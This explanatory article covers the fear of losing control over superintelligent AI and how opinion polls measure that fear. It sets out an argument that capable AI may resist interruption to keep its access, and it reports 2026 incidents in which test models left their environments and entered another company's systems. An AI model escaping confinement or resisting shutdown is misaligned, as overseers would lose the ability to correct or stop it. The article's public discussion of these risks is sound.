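# Fear of superintelligence and of losing control over AI: how the concern is framed and measured

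## What people fear, and how the worry became public

Fear of superintelligence is the worry that people will build artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than themselves and be unable to control it. A few mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s. Most other people knew it from films until 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies signed a warning about the technology they were building. In October 2026, Associated Press reporters wrote in the Los Angeles Times story *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* that the danger of AI evading human control had moved from science fiction to a pressing concern.

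Much of today's AI uses large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write, reason and produce code. A model becomes an agent when its developer connects it to tools such as a web browser and lets it work through a long task with little supervision. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable models of their time.

### What the words mean

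Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do. There is no agreed test for it. When Müller and Bostrom polled AI experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they avoided the term because it was associated with one group of researchers and might have put off the rest. They asked instead about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", though one expert objected that nobody could say what a typical human was.

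Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including physics and negotiation. The idea is usually traced to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 definition, repeated in Müller and Bostrom, covers any intellect that far outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". Campaigners often use a less demanding definition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the campaign by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system slightly better than everyone at two thirds of such tasks would meet this definition but not Bostrom's.

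Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. For example, an agent managing a power company's network might keep cutting supply to a city after engineers have ordered it to stop, while copies of it run on computers they cannot reach. Misuse, by contrast, is harm done by people using AI that does what they want. A criminal gang might use a model to find a security flaw in a hospital's software, lock staff out of the patient records and demand a ransom.

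The term "existential risk" refers to the severity of an outcome, whatever its cause. It covers human extinction and any permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. For example, people might survive in a world where AI systems run the armies and factories, but no later generation could regain control. Misuse could also lead to an existential catastrophe, for instance if a small group used AI to design and release a deadly virus. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist quoted by Hardin, wants systems that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". Misalignment means that a system pursues aims different from those its makers intended, and it is the usual explanation of how people would lose control.

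Many losses of control over AI would be far from existential. For example, an agent might keep deleting a company's files until someone shuts it down.

### The argument in four steps

The reasoning behind the fear is fairly short, and each step has a standard objection.

1. Companies will build AI that outperforms people at most mental work. Designing AI is itself mental work, so a system that is better at it than people could help to design a still better one, and so on. Specialists call this recursive self-improvement, and the burst of progress that might follow an intelligence explosion. The objection is that machines may never get so far, or that intelligence is not one quantity that can keep climbing. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 50 of 123 people who voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence chose "never", according to the results that Müller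 and Bostrom published. That answer is harder to defend now. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, commented in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, that the leading laboratories were very close to AI that can exceed even the best people on almost every measure.

2. People will give these systems goals and let them act. A company might set an agent to reduce the number of customer complaints and leave it to find the means. The objection is that nobody has to build AI this way, since a tool that answers questions or models proteins can be useful without acting on its own. Many campaigners against superintelligence say the same, and ask for such tools in its place. Companies are already selling agents, though.

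3. The goals may differ from what people want. The agent could reduce complaints by hiding the complaint form. Better instructions would prevent that particular failure, but there is a deeper difficulty: engineers do not write a model's aims line by line. They reward good behaviour in training and hope that it carries over to situations the training never covered. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic object that more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan adds that the exceptions can do more damage when the model is stronger.

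4. A system that outperforms people may be hard to correct. Almost any task goes better if the system stays switched on and keeps its access to money, data and computers. Training that rewards finished tasks can therefore also reward ways of avoiding interruption, although nobody asked for them and no malice is involved. If the system is also better than its overseers at planning and computer security, they may notice too late. The objection is that people own the data centres, can cut the power, and can set other AI systems to watch for trouble.

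Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance that the whole chain holds is found by multiplying the chances of the steps. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. Someone who gives each step an even chance gets about 6 percent. These figures apply only to the conclusion that people may find such a system hard to correct. Concluding that it would cause extinction requires a further argument about what the system would then do.

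Most people who make the argument are talking about systems that do not exist yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI pursue intended aims), believes that AI could kill everyone. But Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models is low and that the worry is superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, as the Financial Express reported in *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Failing to imagine something is weak evidence about it, and Wang's view is striking mainly because Meta is one of the companies at the frontier of AI.

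### From a 1965 paper to open letters

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core of this reasoning in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the modern worry is about whether that condition would hold, but the paper was hopeful overall. Good argued in the abstract that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

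Other specialists were already divided. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists and asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered that question thought the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom described much the same division between people who were concerned and people who ignored the matter or considered it science fiction.

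Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to general readers in 2014, when hardly anyone had used the technology it warned about. The same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed that. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They cited several fears: propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization". The letter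 eventually drew 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them.

The second warning of 2023 came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its authority came from its signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and notes that leaders from Meta had not signed. Unlike the year's first warning, the statement did not mention jobs or propaganda and made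 no demands, so the executives could sign it without promising to do anything differently.

The Future of Life Institute launched the next appeal, its Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement renewed the demand, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition was new and would give the public a say in whether the work goes ahead at all. The signatories were a more mixed group than in 2023, and included the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

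More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the institute's website has since shown 134,015 names. Anyone can sign, so the totals are a better measure of the campaign's reach than of public opinion. According to the newsletter, the main complaint, from the policy analyst Dean Ball and others, is that the statement doesn't explain how a moratorium would work and ignores how hard one would be. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that agreeing on a goal gives people a reason to work out the details. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement and co-wrote the standard AI textbook, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

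### 2026: incidents, resignations and calls to slow down

Until 2026, outsiders had to take most of this on trust. Then AI companies themselves began to report events that looked like small versions of what people feared.

*AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (Entrepreneur, 2026) described a group of departures in February. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The reasons for leaving varied, though journalists tended to group the departures together. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, concerns that have little to do with losing control of a superintelligence.

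In July OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had left their closed test environment, reached the internet and entered another company's systems. Anthropic reported similar cases about a week later, and Meta followed in August. Nobody had told the models to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their testing while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to an Associated Press story that ETV Bharat published as *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). The incidents are good evidence that capable agents will do things their developers neither intended nor foresaw. They are much weaker evidence for the fourth step of the argument above, because the developers could still stop the tests and change the safeguards.

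The calls for a slower pace came from inside the industry. Anthropic had said in June that the world would benefit from the option to slow or temporarily pause AI work, as Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. On 28 July employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. One copy carries 1,171 names, and Nolan later put the number above 1,300. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, without saying whether anyone should use them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

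OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, but in an interview released the same day he said that developers might have to pace their work so that society has time to adapt. According to AFP's *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026), he attached the condition that the arrangement must not look like collusion among the leading companies or like regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

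On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X that accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press. Earlier resignations had carried similar warnings, but this time Hubinger and Marks, who both still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had written. Marks added that more senior employees were more concerned.

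By then, Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, as The Straits Times noted in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Nolan reports that OpenAI paused some training to investigate its incidents, then on 28 August began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Sceptics have long suspected that companies advertise the danger of their products to make them seem all-powerful, and in September both firms were preparing to sell shares to the public. The suspicion applies better to a company's own statements than to Coxon, who called both firms irresponsible just before those sales and denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt".

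Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would outlaw superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Neither chamber has passed it.

### One word, two senses

While Sanders and Casar were trying to ban superintelligence, President Donald Trump was adopting the word as a name for all AI. Croxton (2026) observed the same week, in *'Super Intelligence'*, that this rebranding used an existing technical term. On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. He and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord the same day.

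The order, whose text the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, changed the name of artificial intelligence to "Super Intelligence" but kept the existing legal definition. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which includes spam filters and programs that recommend films. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress could write into law.

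Trump says the new term better captures the promise of the technology. According to the Hindustan Times, the White House wants to improve the image of an industry that many Americans blame for high electricity prices and lost jobs. If so, the word is an odd choice, because writers on the subject have used the idea behind it for sixty years to describe what they feared.

It is unclear how far the official usage will spread. The order binds no private company and carries no penalty, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What’s In A Name?* (2026). Trump has since called people who still use the old term "the enemy" and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would make the new one mandatory. A mandate would probably need a formal rule and could face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans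 to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Early in December, Giella found both terms on federal departments' websites, sometimes on the same page.

The Sanders and Casar bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to The Standard's article *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That definition excludes a film recommender, which counts as Super Intelligence under the executive order.

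A careful reader can tell the government's two capitalised words from the older single word in print, but they sound the same over the telephone. If a pollster asked Americans in November 2026 whether superintelligence worried them, some might have thought of a future machine beyond anyone's control, and others of a chatbot, a new data centre nearby or a job that AI could take. Both groups could truthfully answer "very concerned". Pollsters can reduce the confusion by defining the term in the question, but answers from before and after September 2026 are hard to compare wherever the question left it undefined.

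## What a survey answer about AI danger measures

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, the polling company Ipsos found that 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to ABC News's account of the poll, carried in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks. The pollsters asked about different things, concern and perceived level of risk, though a newspaper could report either number as the share of Americans who fear AI.

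### Five things that headlines call fear

An emotion is a feeling, such as dread or unease. Concern, in a poll, is a respondent's report of being worried. A probability estimate is a judgement of how likely an event is, which a person can make without feeling anything. A ranking of priorities compares AI's importance with that of other problems, such as prices or crime. A policy preference is a view about what governments or companies should do.

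Suppose a nurse puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity this century at 5 percent. If a pollster asks how concerned she is, she answers "very", because a one-in-twenty chance of everyone dying is terrible. If the pollster asks whether extinction is likely, she says no. She seldom thinks about it, and she names rents and the cost of health care as the country's biggest problems. She wants independent safety tests for AI companies but would oppose a halt, because her hospital uses AI to help read scans. Her views are consistent, yet she would count as frightened in a poll on concern but not in polls on probability or priorities. Her neighbour might also think that machines will probably replace humanity in a thousand years, and not mind.

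Pollsters rarely measure fear of AI directly. YouGov (2026), an online polling company, came close in the spring, when it asked 1,099 American citizens to choose any number of words describing how they felt about advances in AI. "Cautious" drew 54 percent, "concerned" 47 percent and "skeptical" 38 percent, but people can be cautious or skeptical without being afraid. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) came closer in April 2023 by asking how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. It estimated that 72 percent of American adults worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10 percent worried a lot.

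People also judge the danger to society separately from the danger to themselves. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40 percent of Americans called generative AI, which produces text and images, very or extremely risky for society, but only 23 percent called it that risky for themselves.

Psychologists have built longer questionnaires to measure the feeling itself. Wang and Wang's AI anxiety scale, published in 2022, has 21 statements in four groups, about learning to use AI, losing work to it, its misuse or malfunction, and humanlike machines. The researchers tried it on about 300 people, checked that answers within each group rose and fell together, and tested whether scores predicted people's motivation to learn about AI. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski's Threats of Artificial Intelligence scale (2021) covers particular uses, such as medical treatment,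 hiring and lending. They gave it to 891 people and checked that the same structure of answers appeared for each use. Both teams designed their scales before ChatGPT's release, and neither scale covers extinction or has people estimate a probability. Someone who dislikes humanoid robots could score high on Wang and Wang's scale without ever having thought about losing control of a superintelligence.

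Asking for a probability is also difficult because most people have no practice in giving one. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) mentions an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that asked Americans how likely AI is to cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, but the median was about 15 percent, meaning that half the respondents gave that figure or more. A reporter could fairly write either that people typically see almost no risk or that the median respondent sees a chance of about one in seven.

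People's priorities and policy preferences can differ from what their answers about AI danger suggest. In mid-2026, only 6 percent of voters in a poll by the magazine The Argument put AI among their top two issues. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But when the interviewers offered four options for the pace of development, 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted AI stopped completely. Many also thought the United States needed AI to compete with China, which gave them a reason to want it despite the worry.

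### Four polls side by side

Two other results often appear alongside those of Quinnipiac and Ipsos. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports The Argument's finding that 27 percent of voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of the danger, asked Americans to list possible causes of extinction, and 24 percent of respondents named AI.

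| Poll | Question | Answers on offer | Fieldwork | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very, somewhat, not so, or not at all concerned | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults, by telephone | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | Risk of various outcomes from the growth of AI, human extinction among them | "High risk", among other ratings | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited online panel; half of them for some questions | 33% high risk |
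| The Argument, in Jain | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | "Likely", among other answers | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely |
| Existential Risk Observatory | List three events, most probable first, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years" | None: respondents wrote their own | Latest of four surveys; the first was in December 2022 | 300 English-speaking adults in the US, from the online panel Prolific | 24% named AI |

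The comparison between Quinnipiac and Ipsos is the most useful because the polls were otherwise so similar. Both pollsters drew random samples of all American adults, and they finished about two weeks apart. The 40-point gap therefore most likely comes from the wording of the questions and answers. "Could potentially threaten" is a very weak claim, which could be true even if AI never killed anyone. "High risk" is a stronger claim, and extinction is a far more definite event than a threat to survival. Ipsos respondents also rated extinction alongside more familiar dangers, which may have made it seem remote by comparison. 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, and 65 percent saw a high risk of many jobs being lost.

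A third poll from the same weeks supports this reading. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The share who "see a risk" is therefore 17, 37 or 63 percent, depending on which answers an editor counts. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) counted all three. The 37 percent figure is close to Ipsos's 33 percent, and the 63 percent figure is ten points below Quinnipiac's 73.

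The Argument's 27 percent is harder to interpret. Its pollsters surveyed registered voters, who tend to be older and more settled than adults in general, before OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments. Either difference could explain the six-point gap with Ipsos's result. The wording might too, since "likely" and "high risk" don't mean the same thing. A 10 percent chance of a plane crashing would be an extremely high risk, but the crash would still be unlikely. If respondents used the words that strictly, far fewer of them should have chosen "likely" than "high risk". The two shares are fairly close, which suggests that many people use both to mean that the danger is serious.

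The Observatory's 24 percent, by contrast, is the share of people who think of AI when they think about extinction. Those people may still consider extinction almost impossible. Readers raised this objection when the group published its results. The author agreed but doubted that it made much difference.

None of the four questions separates loss of control from misuse. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52 percent said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent said autonomous AI agents. A large part of the 73 percent may therefore have had misuse in mind.

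### From "concerned" to "believes there is a risk"

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five surveys for the statistics site Our World in Data. The article quotes the Quinnipiac question, which asked how concerned people were, not what they believed. Roser nevertheless writes that most Americans (73 percent) "believe there is a risk that AI could threaten the survival of humanity".

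It is reasonable, up to a point, to infer from people's concern that they put the chance above zero, since it would be odd to be concerned about something they thought impossible. Some of the 14 percent who were "not so concerned" presumably also see a small risk, so the true share may be higher than 73 percent. In the Politico poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, which also suggests that most people see some risk.

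But the answer is a poor measure of how large people think the risk is. Rethink Priorities made this criticism in 2023 of a YouGov question about AI ending the human race. A respondent who says "very concerned" may mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be dreadful, that the thought makes them anxious, or some mixture of these. The nurse with her 5 percent means that it would be dreadful. Quinnipiac's wording also assumes that there is a reason for concern. Someone who rejects that premise can only answer "not concerned at all", which is also the natural answer for someone who accepts the danger but feels nothing about it.

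Quinnipiac's earlier results give another reason for doubt. In March, it asked how concerned people were about AI in general, and 38 percent were very concerned and 42 percent somewhat concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Six months later, it asked about human survival, and 38 percent were again very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. One would expect far fewer people to be very concerned about the most extreme thing AI might do than about AI in general. Perhaps many respondents hear "AI" and "concerned" and report their general opinion of the technology. Or the summer's incidents and September's resignations may have raised concern about survival to the level of the general concern. Asking the same people both questions would help distinguish these explanations.

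Roser's sentence is right if "a risk" means some chance, however small. A reader would be wrong to conclude from it that three quarters of Americans expect AI to threaten humanity, because only about a third choose answers like "high risk" or "likely" when pollsters offer them. Roser's main conclusion, that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, is unaffected because it is based on other questions.

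### Middle answers

Offering a middle answer can change how positive the public appears to be about AI. The Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether the growing use of AI made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Fifty-two percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. When Ipsos asked in October whether AI was good or bad for society, 57 percent said bad and 42 percent said good. The negative shares are similar, but the positive share is more than four times as large in the Ipsos poll. A campaigner could therefore truthfully report that one American in eleven is positive about AI, while a company could report two in five.

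The questions differ in other ways too, so the middle option may not explain the whole gap. Two polls on data centres are more closely matched. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 65 percent of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24 percent supported one. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 people about new data centres in their area and counted "neither" as an answer. Thirty percent chose it, while 49 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favour. Here, the poll with a middle option found much less opposition but only slightly less support. A middle option seems to draw people with weak opinions, whichever side they would otherwise have taken.

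Quinnipiac's survival question had no middle answer. Someone who had never thought about the issue, or who felt slightly uneasy after that month's news, had to choose between "somewhat concerned" and "not so concerned". Almost half of the 73 percent who said they were concerned chose "somewhat". Many of them may hold a firm view, but the 38 percent who said they were very concerned is a safer measure of real worry.

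### Agreeing with statements: the example of 2023

Survey researchers have known for decades that people tend to agree with statements put to them, a tendency called acquiescence. Agreeing is polite and takes less effort than thinking of an objection, and a respondent may assume that a pollster would not read out a foolish statement. Acquiescence is strongest on subjects people haven't considered before.

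In May 2023, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,415 American adults whether AI threatened humanity's future. According to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* (2023), 61 percent agreed that it did, 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent were not sure. Later that year, Rethink Priorities asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In that survey, 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed.

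In an April survey of 2,444 adults, Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. It estimated that only 4 percent of the population would choose AI. Nuclear war came first with 42 percent, and AI ranked below every other specific threat on the list, including asteroids and pandemics. From the same survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 22 percent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within the next 50 years, and 9 percent thought so for the next ten.

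Opinion moved somewhat during those months, as that spring's letters and warnings reached the news, but it can't have moved from 4 percent to 59 percent. The two results are compatible because the Center for AI Safety's sentence is about policy. A person may think nuclear war is much more likely than AI to end humanity and still want governments to work on AI as well. The sentence is also easy to accept, since rejecting it seems to imply that preventing extinction is not important.

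When Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers, 31 percent disagreed with the sentence. Of these, 36 percent said that other problems mattered more, and many objected to the comparison with nuclear war. About 22 percent said that AI was not a threat yet. Another 23 percent, or about 7 percent of everyone who answered, said that AI would not cause extinction. People who disagreed therefore mostly objected to how AI was ranked against other problems or to the timing of the threat. The survey answers don't establish that the 59 percent believed in an AI catastrophe or that the others had ruled one out.

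The time limit also made a difference. YouGov had asked that spring how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a time limit, and 44 percent said very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities suggested that some of these respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. Its own figure for the next 50 years was half as large, at 22 percent, though it also used a different answer scale.

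Acquiescence can produce odd combinations of answers when a poll presents several predictions in turn. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo how likely they thought various futures were. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that 61 percent thought AI would probably keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If most respondents also gave the answer in the title, at least a tenth gave both. AI weaker than people could still destroy humanity, for instance by helping someone start a nuclear war, but a simpler explanation is that some respondents found each prediction plausible as they read it.

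One remedy is a balanced question, which describes two opposing views and asks which is closer to the respondent's own, so that a tendency to agree favors neither view. Rethink Priorities tried something similar when it asked about the proposed six-month pause in AI research and mentioned that other technology leaders opposed it. It found 51 percent support, compared with 58 to 61 percent in YouGov's versions. Most people who backed the pause seem to have meant it, but several points of the support came from YouGov's wording.

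### Prompted and open questions

A list reminds people of things they would not have thought of. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Elsey and Moss estimated that 9 percent of the British public would name AI. In 2023, YouGov let Britons pick up to three causes from a list, and about 17 percent chose AI or robots.

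Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 58 percent writing it down and 38 percent picking it from the list. Elsey and Moss think this happened because their respondents nearly always filled in all three spaces, while YouGov's seem to have chosen about two causes each. The extra answers should have raised the figure for AI too, but fewer people wrote AI down than picked it from the list. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it on a list, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

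If embarrassment kept some people from writing down a fear of superintelligence, an open question is difficult to use for tracking opinion over time. Warnings from company executives and Nobel laureates make the fear more respectable, so more people might write it down without being any more worried. An open question is still a good way to find out what people have in mind before a pollster suggests anything. A danger that occurs to someone unprompted is more likely to affect how they vote or what they talk about than one they tick on a list.

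### Margins of error

Even a perfect question gives a slightly wrong answer if the pollster asks only a thousand people, because another thousand would have answered a little differently. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a margin of error. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. The range from 1.96 standard errors below the sample's result to 1.96 above it will include the true figure in about 95 of every 100 such samples. Pollsters usually set p to 0.5, which gives the widest margin, and quote that margin for the whole poll.

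Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults in March 2026. The formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25/1,397), or 2.6 percentage points, but Quinnipiac reported 3.3 because it included the design effect, the precision a poll loses by not being a simple random sample. Some groups answer the telephone less often than others, so pollsters give more weight to the people they do reach in those groups. This increases the margin of error because the result depends more heavily on those people's answers. A Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) document from July lists region, gender, age, education, race, party and the 2024 presidential vote among the characteristics it weights for.

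The design effect is the square of the ratio between the two margins of error, (3.3/2.6)², or about 1.6. Quinnipiac's 1,397 interviews gave about the same precision as 880 from a simple random sample.

Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* reports that the September poll surveyed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points. Al-Ahed is the outlet of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah and had no part in the poll, but the figures fit Quinnipiac's usual practice, with a design effect of about 1.5. The 73 percent therefore represents a range of about 70 to 76 percent.

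Pollsters don't all calculate the margin of error the same way. ABC News reported a margin of 2.8 points for the questions that Ipsos asked half its sample, about 1,270 people. The simple formula, which ignores weighting, gives 2.7 or 2.8 for that number. Either weighting barely reduced the poll's precision, or the published margin doesn't account for the reduction. With a design effect like that of Quinnipiac's March poll, the margin would be about 3.5 points.

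Even then, chance could explain only about 5 of the 40 points between Quinnipiac's result and Ipsos's. It could explain about 4 of the 6 points between Ipsos's result and The Argument's, a gap small enough for a modest effect of wording, date or sample to explain.

### Who answers

The formula assumes that the pollster chose people at random. Quinnipiac comes close to this by calling random telephone numbers, and Ipsos, Pew, Gallup and Annenberg recruit their online panels at random, mostly by post. Surveys on opt-in panels, such as those of YouGov and Prolific, are cheaper and much more common. People join these panels by themselves, usually for money. Weighting can correct an opt-in sample for age or education, but it can't easily correct for the differences between people who sign up for surveys and people who don't. Those who sign up may use AI more than most.

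Some people on these panels also click through the questions without reading them. Roser left opt-in polls out of the comparison for reasons like these, and cites one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew found 3 percent on its random panel.

Careless answers matter most when the true figure is small. Suppose a tenth of respondents choose "yes" or "no" at random. If 3 percent of the others hold a belief, the poll will show about 8 percent. If 70 percent hold it, the poll will show 68 percent. Opt-in polls are therefore least reliable for answers that few people give, like "AI will almost certainly destroy humanity". They seem to have been fairly accurate on the broader question in 2026, since Politico's online poll and Ipsos's random-sample poll had similar results.

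### Has the Observatory's figure really risen?

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked its open question four times. AI appeared on 7 percent of lists in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in the latest survey. The group counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology".

To test whether a rise is larger than chance would produce, one combines the uncertainty of both surveys. The Observatory gives its sample size once, as 300, in describing the method, so the calculation assumes about 300 people each time. For the step from 15 to 24 percent, the margin of error on the difference is

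1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/300 + 0.24 × 0.76/300)

which comes to 6.3 points. The rise was 9 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The true increase could be anything from about 3 points to about 15. If the samples had a design effect of 1.6, the margin would be 8 points and the rise would still exceed it, though not by much. The same goes for smaller samples: with 150 people in each survey, the margin would be 8.9. The step from 12 to 15 percent, on the other hand, is well within the margin, and the one from 7 to 12 is barely outside it. The whole rise from 7 to 24 percent is about three times what chance could plausibly produce.

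The calculation accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled, and Prolific's members are not a random sample of Americans. If more respondents worked with AI in the latest survey than in 2024, the figure would rise even if the public's view had not changed. Each list also has only three places. As memories of Covid-19 fade, fewer people may list a pandemic, and some may list AI instead without having become more afraid of it.

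The Observatory calls its method rough, says that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and does not consider the 24 percent very meaningful by itself. It puts more trust in the direction of change, since it used the same question and the same panel throughout. That is sensible, because the careless respondents were presumably there in 2022 too and can't easily explain why more than three times as many people now think of AI.

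## How many people worry, and how this has changed

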